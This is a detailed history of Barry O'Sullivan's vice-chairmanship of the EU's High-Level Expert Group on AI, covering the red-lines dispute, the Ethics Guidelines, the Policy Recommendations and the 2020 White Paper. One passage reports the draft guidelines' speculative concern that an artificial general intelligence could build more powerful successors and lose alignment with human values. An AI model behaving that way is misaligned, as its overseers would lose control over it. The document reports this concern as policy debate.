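# Barry O'Sullivan as vice-chair of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

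## How O'Sullivan became vice-chair and how the group worked

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a body of about fifty experts that advised the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, from June 2018 to July 2020. Its two main documents were the "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" (the Ethics Guidelines), guidance for people who develop and use AI systems, and the "Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI" (the Policy Recommendations), advice to EU institutions and national governments. Neither had legal force. The Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In its summary of the group's work, the Commission describes the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines as a guide for its legislation on AI.

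Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork in Ireland, was one of the group's two vice-chairs. He has held the university's Chair of Constraint Programming since 2010, according to the profile *Barry O'Sullivan* on the OECD's AI site. Constraint programming is a branch of AI in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet (no two exams in the same room at the same hour, for instance) and a general-purpose solver searches for an answer that satisfies them all. O'Sullivan led the field's international association from 2007 to 2012, as Rise of AI's *Prof. Barry O'Sullivan* records, and founded the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at Cork. The same biography mentions his consulting firm, AI Machina, which offered its services to governments and multinationals. In 2014 he became the first Irish board member of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence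 (EurAI), which represents AI researchers across the continent, and in August 2016 its deputy president, according to Irish Tech News' *Professor Barry O'Sullivan elected as Deputy President*. EurAI lists him as president from 2018 to 2020, the same years he was vice-chair of the AI HLEG.

### Why the Commission wanted the group

In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of state and government of the EU countries meet, called for a European approach to AI. The Commission published its strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", on 25 April 2018. The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework.

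The expert group was to support all three, so its brief went well beyond ethics. DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, set up the group and served as its secretariat. Its deputy head, Khalil Rouhana, told members at the first meeting that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in investment and had to catch up, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). He gave a goal of €20 billion a year after 2020.

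There were too many sets of ethical principles for AI, because governments, companies and campaign groups were all publishing their own. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Nathalie Smuha (2019) explains that the Commission wanted one European framework, concrete enough for practitioners to apply. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group from inside DG CONNECT, and her article both describes in detail how the group worked and defends it.

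The Commission opened its call for members on 9 March 2018, some weeks before the strategy appeared, and closed it on 9 April. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* set out three tasks for the group: to advise on AI policy for the medium and long term, to help the Commission reach a wider public through an online forum (the European AI Alliance), and to propose ethics guidelines. In a footnote, the Commission stated that nothing the group wrote would bind it to any particular follow-up.

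People could apply in a personal capacity, which required them to act independently and have no conflicts of interest, or to represent an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations could also apply, and those that were selected sent a representative. Members served for two years without pay but had their travel costs covered.

The call was for a group of up to 30. On 14 June the Commission named 52 members, chosen from nearly 500 applications. Its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), gave no reason for the larger number. The members came from business, universities and civil society, and critics later attacked the balance between them.

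### The appointment

O'Sullivan attended the group's first meeting, held in a Brussels hotel on 27 June 2018. Rouhana chaired the opening session and announced towards its end that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the 52 members, would chair the group. Ala-Pietilä had been president of Nokia, as Berlin Science Week notes in its biography of O'Sullivan.

In the call, the Commission had promised to appoint the chair "upon recommendation from the group". But the group had never met before that morning, and the agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), already listed "Appointment of the chair" in a session that the Commission was to run. The members may have recommended Ala-Pietilä, but the minutes do not record it.

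At the close of the same meeting, Rouhana asked for applications to chair the two working groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's DG CONNECT appointed a chair for each working group, and these two people were the vice-chairs of the whole group. The members did not vote on the candidates. O'Sullivan presumably put himself forward in response to Rouhana's request.

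O'Sullivan was appointed vice-chair in July 2018, according to his page at University College Cork and AI Watch's *Barry O'Sullivan*, a biography hosted by the Commission. By 20 September he and the other vice-chair, Nozha Boujemaa, were presenting plans for the two documents. Boujemaa was then director of DATAIA, an AI institute at the French national computing laboratory Inria.

There is no public record of what happened between the call for volunteers and O'Sullivan's appointment. The Commission has not published the number or names of the other applicants, or its reasons for choosing him. It published criteria for members of the group but none for the vice-chairs. His presidency of EurAI and his experience of building a large research centre would have made a good case for him, but that is a guess.

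The two vice-chairs had limited formal power. They reported to Ala-Pietilä, and the rules gave them no extra vote and no veto. DG CONNECT convened the meetings, and the group acted at its request. The vice-chairs' influence came from organising who wrote which part, in what order, and how the parts fitted together.

### Two documents, twelve parts

Boujemaa coordinated the Ethics Guidelines and O'Sullivan the Policy Recommendations. Under each of them, pairs of members served as rapporteurs, meaning that they led the drafting of one part of a document. The slides for the October meeting, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), give the rapporteurs' first names only. Matched with the list of members in the June minutes, they yield this plan:

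| Document and coordinator | Part | Rapporteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines (Boujemaa) | Core values | Aimee van Wynsberghe, Nicolas Petit |
| | Implementation | Virginia Dignum, Jean-François Gagné |
| | Checklist based on use cases | Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, Saskia Steinacker |
| | Red lines | Thomas Metzinger, Urs Bergmann |
| Policy Recommendations (O'Sullivan) | Business | Ieva Martinkenaite, Loubna Bouarfa |
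| | Public sector | Leo Kärkkäinen, Françoise Soulié Fogelman |
| | Research | Fredrik Heintz, Sami Haddadin |
| | Citizens | Catelijne Muller, Virginia Dignum |
| | Funding and investment | Maria Bielikova, Markus Noga |
| | Data and infrastructure | Françoise Soulié Fogelman, Philipp Slusallek |
| | Skills and education | Sabine Köszegi, Thiébaut Weber |
| | Regulation | Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, Ursula Pachl |

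Twenty-one of the 52 members held these posts. The working groups overlapped, since Dignum and Bonefeld-Dahl led parts of both documents. Neither vice-chair is listed as a rapporteur. The "red lines" part, on uses of AI that should never be allowed, belonged to Boujemaa's document, and the chapter on regulation to O'Sullivan's.

### From the first workshop to the public draft

An official from the office of Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner for the digital economy, told the group's first meeting that there was "no time to lose". In its call for applications, the Commission had planned a draft of the guidelines for the summer of 2018, a consultation in the autumn and a final text at the beginning of 2019. But the group did not exist until June. The deadline for the draft moved to the end of the year, while the deadline for the final text moved only to March, so most of the lost time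 was made up by shortening the period between the two.

The group planned its two documents at a workshop in Brussels on 20 September 2018, summarised in the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018). Ala-Pietilä set out the timetable, and Boujemaa and O'Sullivan explained the structure of the documents. The guidelines would be based on "Trusted AI", which required both the right ethical intent and the means to build that intent into the technology. The recommendations would start from the "impacts" that the group wanted to see in Europe and then turn to the "enablers" that would bring them about, such as funding, data and skills. Some experts preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted" because trust would have to come from good results that developers could demonstrate, and the titles of both final documents use "trustworthy".

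On 8 and 9 October the group met at Aalto University, just outside Helsinki. The programme included three hours of drafting in subgroups, a dinner for officials from the member states, and a lunch with Gabriel, at which O'Sullivan was due to introduce the Policy Recommendations. According to the slides, members were to send their first sections to Smuha by 21 October, fill the gaps and produce a first version of the checklist and the recommendations by 16 November, and finish both by 3 December. They could get help with facts from a "help-line" of consultancies, including McKinsey and Accenture.

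Two of O'Sullivan's eight parts were already short of writers. According to the October slides, few members had shown interest in the public sector, "even though crucial topic", or in the part on citizens, for which the slides suggested a new name, "AI for the good of EU citizens". At the meeting of 8 November, the chairs asked every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups because they still needed more written contributions (European Commission, *AI HLEG Meeting*, 2018). The next deadline was now 16 November for the Ethics Guidelines, which had to be ready for the public first, and 3 December for the Policy Recommendations.

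A last workshop on 13 December 2018 covered the recommendations in the morning and the guidelines in the afternoon. The group published the draft guidelines on 18 December. The consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and received over 500 comments, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January, and the group delivered its revised text to the Commission in March.

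By Smuha's count, the members had met nine times by then, sometimes for two days. She acknowledges that the timetable was heavily criticized, including by people in the group, and that nine months was very short for 52 people to write two reports. She responds that the technology was moving quickly and that the guidelines were only a starting point for debate. The group had wanted to test its checklist on a few real cases before releasing it, but the schedule left no time.

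### Votes, dissent and secrecy

The group's rules of procedure shaped its later disputes and limit what outsiders can learn about them. The group had to adopt its documents by consensus "as far as possible". If it could not reach consensus, a simple majority of the members could decide, and anyone who voted against or abstained had the right to attach a statement of their reasons to the document.

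Smuha argues that the consensus rule kept any one camp from imposing its views on the others, which is partly right. Even a single objector had some leverage, because threatening a written dissent could embarrass the group. But the group could fall back on a majority, so nobody had a veto, and an objector who knew that most colleagues disagreed had reason to settle for weaker wording. Every member signed the Ethics Guidelines and none attached a dissent. The signatures are weak evidence of agreement on any particular point, since the first page of the guidelines carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement.

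Each working group prepared its document, but the whole AI HLEG could comment on it and had to adopt it. O'Sullivan therefore could not issue the Policy Recommendations on his own authority, and readers cannot assume that a sentence in them is his personal view merely because he coordinated the text. Under the same rule, he had a say in the Ethics Guidelines, which he signed along with everyone else.

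The group's deliberations were confidential, though a majority of members could have opened them to the public with DG CONNECT's agreement. Members also had a general duty of professional secrecy. DG CONNECT had to publish agendas and minutes, but these reveal little about who argued for what. The minutes of the first meeting give the experts' remarks without names, using phrases such as "it was suggested" or "the group stressed", and the report on the September workshop attributes opinions to "some experts". Much of what is known about the arguments inside the AI HLEG therefore comes from members' own accounts in later interviews and articles. The official papers show what O'Sullivan was responsible for and when he spoke for the group, but hardly ever what he said in its debates.

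### The group's documents

The Commission extended the mandate by a year after the group presented its results in June 2019. O'Sullivan's biography gives his term as 2018 to 2020, while Boujemaa's CV, in aivancity's *Dr. Nozha Boujemaa*, has the other vice-chair's term ending in 2019. Besides a short paper defining AI, which came out on the same day as the Ethics Guidelines, the group produced four documents:

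- **8 April 2019:** *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the final version of the December draft.
- **26 June 2019:** *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, with 33 recommendations.
- **July 2020:** the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a revised form of the checklist in the Ethics Guidelines, which the group finished after the trial it had earlier lacked time for.
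- **July 2020:** "Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations", on how to apply the recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

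## The dispute over red lines in the ethics guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing red lines, or uses of AI to rule out, for the Ethics Guidelines. The published text contains none, and Metzinger blamed the industry members for that.

Boujemaa, not O'Sullivan, coordinated this document. None of the members whose accounts appear below mentions O'Sullivan in connection with the dispute, so there is no basis for placing him on either side.

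### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that he and Bergmann had organised several workshops and marked out forbidden areas. These included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

The two were still working on the red lines in the autumn of 2018. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) for 8 November lists "Red Lines (Thomas & Urs)" as a three-hour session. According to the law firm Freshfields, a version of the guidelines that leaked before publication had a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", headed "Red Lines for the application of AI". The draft that the group published on 18 December used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" instead. The term was therefore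 removed before the public consultation began, and probably only weeks before.

In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI included a note at the head of the section saying that its members had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns, and asked readers for their views. The section still covered all four of Metzinger's areas, but now with arguments on both sides. For example, it described identifying people without their consent as worrying but sometimes desirable, as in detecting fraud or terrorist financing.

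This changed the substance of the guidelines as well as their tone. A red line rules out a system for scoring citizens, whatever its purpose or method. If scoring is only a "critical concern", a company can still build the system once it has satisfied itself that the purpose is legitimate and the method proportionate.

The changes between the December draft and the final text of April 2019 were smaller, and they did not all go in one direction:

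| Use of AI | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Strong concerns where neither existing law nor core values clearly warrant it; default assumption that people have not consented | Clear basis in existing law required; no default assumption about consent |
| AI that hides what it is | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine | Same duty, with "should" for "has to" |
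| Citizen scoring | Warning against large-scale moral scoring by public authorities; in a separate passage, citizens should "never" face systematic scoring by government | Warning extended to private actors; scoring only with a clear justification; no sentence with "never" |
| Autonomous weapons | Fundamental ethical concerns, but a possible reduction in collateral damage; support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Same concerns and same support; no mention of reduced collateral damage |

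The sentence with "never" was the closest thing to a red line in the draft, and its removal was a real loss for Metzinger's side. However, the final text is slightly stricter than the draft on weapons, and it covers scoring by companies as well as governments. The larger retreat from red lines happened before December, out of public view.

### Who pressed for the change

Metzinger gave a more detailed account three years later, in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). After several meetings, he said, Ala-Pietilä told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

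In 2019, Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had already named one of them: Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that the text presented AI favourably and that the term "red lines" was removed.

Two named members agree that industry representatives pushed for the deletion. Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum and the chair's instruction, and EUobserver printed no reply from Ala-Pietilä. Even if Metzinger's memory is exact, Ala-Pietilä may have been siding with industry or simply trying to keep 52 people working together. Those motives are hard to tell apart in a group that had to seek consensus. Bergmann could say more, since he led the subgroup and also worked for a company, but neither article quotes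 him.

Pachl was not a neutral witness either. She and Bonefeld-Dahl jointly drafted the chapter on regulation in O'Sullivan's document, and their preliminary talks had already become heated. On 8 November, they were scheduled to run that subgroup in one room while Metzinger and Bergmann ran theirs in another. Whatever Pachl saw of the argument over red lines, she probably saw elsewhere, perhaps in meetings of the full group.

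Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not answer EUobserver's request. She gave her view of the guidelines publicly in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement from the day they came out. She called them a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced them, and said that members had worked hard to find consensus. She was especially pleased that companies and public bodies would try out the checklist before the group finalised it because, she said, only real-life trials could prevent "unforeseen consequences of policy making". Her reasoning could be used to argue against fixed prohibitions, though she did not mention red lines.

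Gry Hasselbalch, another member and a co-founder of the Danish group DataEthics.eu, accepted in *A human centric approach to AI*, also written on launch day, that there had been a clash over how to balance risks against opportunities. But she thought the public picture of "industry" against "civil society" was very simplistic, because each camp had competing interests inside it. She judged the negotiation a success because all sides had agreed to put human beings at the centre. She also complained of secrecy in ethics initiatives, from the way their members are chosen to the interests at work in the negotiations. She wanted lines drawn on citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, and wrote that these needed regulation with an unequivocal message, which ethics guidelines could not supply.

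Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, described the group's discussions while the draft was out for consultation as "intense, difficult and at times emotional". She later told EUobserver that Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, had proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines into the group's text. Köszegi did not object to the wording, but members were angry because they thought Google did not live up to it, and they refused.

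### The passage on long-term risks

The group also cut back a passage on what AI might become in the distant future, in this case reportedly under pressure from academics.

The fifth critical concern in the December draft, "Potential longer-term concerns", had three examples. Conscious AI systems, if anyone could build them, might suffer in large numbers and have rights. "Artificial moral agents", systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, might make it harder to hold humans responsible. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, might design ever more powerful successors and lose its alignment with human values, even if its makers had built those values in carefully. The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted that the probability of such scenarios might be very low, but recommended spending money on understanding them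 better because the harm could be very high. According to a separate note, this part of the draft had been "highly controversial" among the members.

The final April text keeps the heading, followed by a short paragraph calling for regular assessments of such concerns, but omits the detailed examples. According to a footnote, some members consider AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence long-term concerns, while many others think them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" except for the footnote. That overstates the cut, but the final text does not explain why anyone was worried.

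According to the same article, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, was first author on the study from which the draft took its five ethical principles, and Dignum, an academic specialist in AI ethics, was a co-author. Klöver and Fanta do not say which member told them of the threat, and they quote no response from either academic.

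Neither of the two represented a company. Klöver and Fanta note that Floridi had recently been willing to join a Google ethics board, but offer no evidence that this was connected to the threat. The footnote suggests a more ordinary motive, namely that many members did not believe in the scenarios.

Smuha, the Commission's coordinator, does not mention a threat, but her account is consistent with one. She writes that AGI and artificial moral agents caused more discussion than any other subject, and that members were still debating them in the last hour of the last meeting before they adopted the guidelines. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were risks at all. Respondents to the public consultation were just as divided. Smuha adds that members often did not split by stakeholder group on the most controversial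 points. As a former official defending the process, she had a reason to play down conflict between industry and the other members, but the best example supporting her on this point comes from two journalists who were highly critical of industry's influence.

If both stories are true, company representatives and academics both got their way by threatening to walk out. Because the group sought consensus, the members most willing to leave had an advantage, and they usually wanted something removed.

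### Seven requirements instead of prohibitions

In place of a list of forbidden uses, the final guidelines offer a method for checking any use. It starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to understand how a system works and who answers for it). The draft had a fifth, "beneficence" or doing good, whose inclusion was among the most disputed points in the group. From the principles the group derived seven requirements, down from ten in the draft:

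- **Human agency and oversight:** people keep control over the system and can make their own informed decisions.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
- **Transparency:** others can trace and explain the system's decisions, and its makers are honest about its limits.
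- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and consults the people it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the developer considers effects on the environment, on society and on democracy.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

A checklist then turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or use a system.

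The requirements can conflict. For example, more transparency may mean less privacy. The group wrote in its draft that there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs. After the consultation it added a section on them, and Smuha highlights two rules from that section. One is that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and nobody may balance them against other goods. The other is that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system "should not proceed in that form".

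Metzinger's complaint to Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document", goes too far. The document contains absolute principles, but it does not absolutely forbid any application. The difference matters in practice because someone has to decide whether a given system violates human dignity. The guidelines leave that decision to the company or authority that wants to use the system, which faces no consequences if it decides wrongly.

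EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the guidelines' seven requirements in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were too vague for a legal act.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called what had happened "ethics washing", a term already in use for adopting ethical principles in order to avoid binding rules. He argued to Klöver and Fanta that binding law threatens some companies' business models, so they gain from every delay, and a long public debate about ethics provides that delay. In his account, the resulting principles are voluntary, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. If companies also help to write the principles, they can strike out anything with real force, which is how he understood the loss of the red lines. Politicians sometimes go along with this, he said, because a show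 of ethics can substitute for regulation. He wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate.

He also objected to the idea of "trustworthy AI" itself, calling it "conceptual nonsense" in a commentary that week, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with a reliable AI system just becomes more effective at misconduct. He concluded that the talk of trust was decoration for an investment strategy.

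In the same commentary, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. He thought that the United States and China had nothing comparable, and guidelines can be the best available and still serve to delay a law. But his praise does rule out the crudest version of the charge, that the guidelines are empty. Klöver and Fanta also found them "remarkably concrete".

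Smuha replies that the group could not write binding rules because the Commission had asked for voluntary ones, and that plenty of existing EU law already applied to AI. The members stated in both versions of the guidelines that they did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. When respondents to the consultation raised the same charge as Metzinger, the group set up a small "legal task force" to go through the text. It separated legal duties from ethical ones and made "lawful" a separate condition of trustworthy AI. The group also explained that trustworthiness covered the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself, which answers much of Metzinger's conceptual point. None of this answers his claim about motives, because a company can sign such a statement while still hoping to avoid regulation.

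There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Ethics Guidelines would not be ready in time, and that it had not resumed the discussion by April. They remark that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, but they attribute the break to the Commission's timetable, not to industry manoeuvring. The group still delivered its advice on regulation in June.

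The argument failed as a prediction that ethics would replace law. By the summer of 2019 the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The proposal took until April 2021, but the resulting AI Act is binding, and its Article 5 bans practices that the European Commission describes as posing "unacceptable risks to fundamental rights and European values". Nobody can show whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines. The narrower claim, that industry representatives used their seats to keep prohibitions out of the guidelines, has better support, because the drafts show that the red lines were removed, and Pachl and Metzinger both say who wanted them removed.

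Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could now draw convincing red lines. But less than three months after the guidelines appeared, the expert group used its Policy Recommendations, which O'Sullivan coordinated, to return to the "critical concerns" and call for the EU to explore binding rules on them.

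## The policy recommendations O'Sullivan coordinated and O'Sullivan's own accounts

The Policy Recommendations covered what EU institutions and national governments should fund, teach, buy and regulate. O'Sullivan's slides from after his term, *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, list all 33 recommendations under the four "impacts" and four "enablers" that the group had planned as headings in 2018.

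| | Part | Recommendations | One of them, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | Humans and society | 1–5 | Monitor the effects of AI on society |
| | Private sector | 6–8 | Set up public-private partnerships by sector |
| | Public sector | 9–12 | Use public purchasing to promote trustworthy AI |
| | Research | 13–16 | Draw up a European research roadmap |
| Enablers | Data and infrastructure | 17–20 | Support cybersecurity for AI |
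| | Skills and education | 21–25 | Retrain the current workforce |
| | Governance and regulation | 26–30 | Review EU laws and revise them if necessary |
| | Funding and investment | 31–33 | Reward investment in trustworthy AI |

The 33 recommendations contain more than a hundred specific proposals, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation whose founders include Catelijne Muller and Virginia Dignum, who led the drafting of the part on citizens.

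The October 2018 plan listed four impacts, with business first and citizens last. The part on citizens had been short of writers. When the subgroups split up to work in Helsinki, the European Commission scheduled sessions for six of O'Sullivan's eight parts, leaving out citizens and the public sector. In the finished document, the part on humans and society comes first. It is not known whether O'Sullivan, the rapporteurs or the full group moved it.

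### The chapter on regulation

Regulation was the most contentious of the eight parts, and its two rapporteurs came from opposing sides, Pachl representing consumers and Bonefeld-Dahl the technology industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl wanted the group to examine whether existing law still protected consumers. The questions included which company was liable when several had contributed to a faulty system, how people could defend themselves against an automated decision, and whether they had a right to know that they were talking to a machine.

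One argument for pairing Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl was that the other members could probably accept any sentence they both accepted. But each could delay whatever the other wanted most, and a pair like that tends to settle on general wording.

They also had little time. The group's talks on legislation were interrupted in November 2018 and had still not resumed when the Ethics Guidelines came out, which left about eleven weeks at most to settle the chapter. The interruption may have affected the other parts less, since the group spent the morning of its December workshop on the recommendations.

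### Rules in proportion to risk

In Recommendation 26, the group called for policy based on risk. Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, an analysis for an Irish think tank, explains that the group wanted "risk classes" so that the response to each use of AI would be proportionate to the danger. For example, a spam filter might need no new rules, while a system that decides who receives a welfare benefit might need testing before anyone relies on it. For especially risky systems, the group recommended the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. It also warned against "prescriptive regulation", which it feared would hold back innovation, and preferred rules based on principles.

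Both rapporteurs could accept this because a risk-based system can be strict or lenient, depending on who sorts the uses into classes and how many end up in the highest-risk class. The group left those decisions to lawmakers.

Recommendation 27 is that governments and the Commission review existing law before writing more, by listing every EU law that matters for AI and checking whether it still works as intended. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a law firm's summary, the group thought that data protection law might be too rigid when researchers needed access to public data. The group also thought it might protect people too little, because its duties of transparency and explanation did not extend to non-personal data. For example, a system that ranks neighbourhoods using aggregate statistics can affect residents without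 processing data about any individual.

The group also wanted competition authorities to consider how much data a company holds when assessing its market power, and it advised against giving AI systems legal personality.

In Recommendation 28, the group asked policymakers to consider a mandatory "Trustworthy AI assessment" for AI systems that could have a significant impact on people's lives. This would have turned the voluntary assessment in the Ethics Guidelines into a legal duty for part of the market. The recommendation counts against the view that the whole group was using ethics to avoid regulation.

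The wording on regulation is cautious, though. Lawmakers should "potentially revise" EU laws, "consider the need for new regulation" and "consider whether" existing institutions need to change. The titles in the research part have firmer verbs, such as "build", "increase" and "expand".

### Scoring and surveillance

The group was more direct about some uses of AI. It called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, which made the headline of Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019). Eleven weeks earlier, in the Ethics Guidelines, the group had accepted scoring with a clear justification. The proposed ban covered only "mass scale" scoring, so it would not necessarily have applied to a bank rating loan applicants.

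The group acknowledged that governments might be tempted to "secure society" by watching everyone. It called such a pervasive system "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). It asked governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance and to set tight rules for the use of AI in national security. Its proposals also covered surveillance by companies. The surveillance proposals are weaker than the proposal on scoring, because a government can argue that its surveillance is proportionate.

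The document covers all four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to put off limits. Besides scoring, the group opposed unjustified biometric tracking and identification of people, such as by facial recognition, and wanted the development of lethal autonomous weapons monitored and restricted. It also proposed requiring whoever deploys an AI system to disclose that it is not human, as JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reported.

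The phrase "red lines" reappears in Recommendation 29.3, which proposes a permanent dialogue with the people and organisations affected by AI "to define red lines" and to discuss applications that risk unacceptable harm. Metzinger had wanted the group to draw the lines itself, but the recommendation leaves them to be drawn later.

Hasselbalch (2019), a member of the group, explains in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations* how the concerns returned. She writes that she raised all of them again near the end of drafting, both aloud and in writing, and added a few of her own, including childhood. Recommendation 4.1 states that children should grow up free of unsolicited monitoring and profiling, and should enter adulthood with a "clean slate" of stored data. Hasselbalch had never minded much whether the Ethics Guidelines said "red lines" or "critical concerns", as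 long as the areas were included. She had already argued in April that these areas needed regulation, so a document addressed to lawmakers was the right place for them.

Members who had resisted prohibitions in April accepted one in June, perhaps because a recommended ban would have no effect until the EU legislated, whereas companies were supposed to start applying the Ethics Guidelines at once. But no member has given this as the reason. Hasselbalch does not mention O'Sullivan's part in the change.

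### Reactions from inside and outside the group

Pachl later told EUobserver that the chapter on regulation had come out "rather watered-down". The cautious verbs support her assessment. As one of the two rapporteurs, she knew what the chapter could have been, but she was also judging a compromise in which she had made concessions. Her criticism was of the chapter on regulation, and the ban on mass scoring is hardly watered down. EUobserver does not report which proposals the group weakened or who insisted on it.

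DIGITALEUROPE (2019), her co-rapporteur's organisation, was happier. In a statement on launch day, it supported the overall approach but disagreed with some recommendations, which it did not name. It highlighted the principle-based approach to regulation, built on proportionality, risk and existing law, and welcomed the proposal for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a new product under a regulator's supervision. It did not highlight the scoring ban.

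Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was another member of the group. In Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, she argued that Europe needed clarity on "safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" more than it needed wider use of AI. Her organisation welcomed the call to ban mass scoring, the proposed limits on biometrics and the plan for red lines. It mainly objected that the document as a whole aimed to get as much AI into use as possible, as soon as possible. The table of contents partly supports this objection, since only five of the 33 recommendations are in the chapter on governance and regulation, and a large share of the others are about promoting AI or paying for it. The Commission had asked for this emphasis by making investment part of the group's brief from the start.

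The main academic critique came from Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2020), he finds "significant deficits" in how the group framed the problem, whom it represented and what expertise it had. He also argues that the group failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure underlying the information economy.

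Veale's criticism goes further than Pachl's complaint. Pachl wanted firmer rules for AI systems, but such rules may not address who owns the data and computing systems that everyone else depends on. A company could pass every trustworthiness assessment and still have a dominant position. The group did make proposals on market power and commercial surveillance, but these are single items in a list of over a hundred, and Veale's criticism is about how the group understood the problem.

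### The 2020 White Paper

The European Commission took its next step towards a law on 19 February 2020, when it published its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and also a member of the group, angrily criticised it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background.

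They complained first about how the Commission had treated them. It had not asked the group for direct input, waited for its final results or sent members a copy of the White Paper, which they had read about in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

They also thought the Commission had left out important proposals. The group had recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. The professors would have trained ethicists for companies and public institutions, and organised public debates. The White Paper did not include this proposal or address autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution calling for negotiations on a ban.

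Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's third objection was to how the Commission handled risk. The White Paper divided AI into high-risk and low-risk, partly by economic sector, and proposed strict checks only for high-risk AI. They replied that software moves from one sector to another and that risks change over time. They feared that harmful systems would enter Europe because nobody had labelled them high-risk.

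They did not reject every proposal, and thought the strongest was a requirement to check AI systems before sale, which is close to the mandatory assessment in recommendation 28.

The White Paper gives some evidence that the group's work mattered. The Commission had received feedback from organisations that voluntarily tried out the checklist in the Ethics Guidelines. It reported that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It used this finding to argue for a regulatory framework with binding rules.

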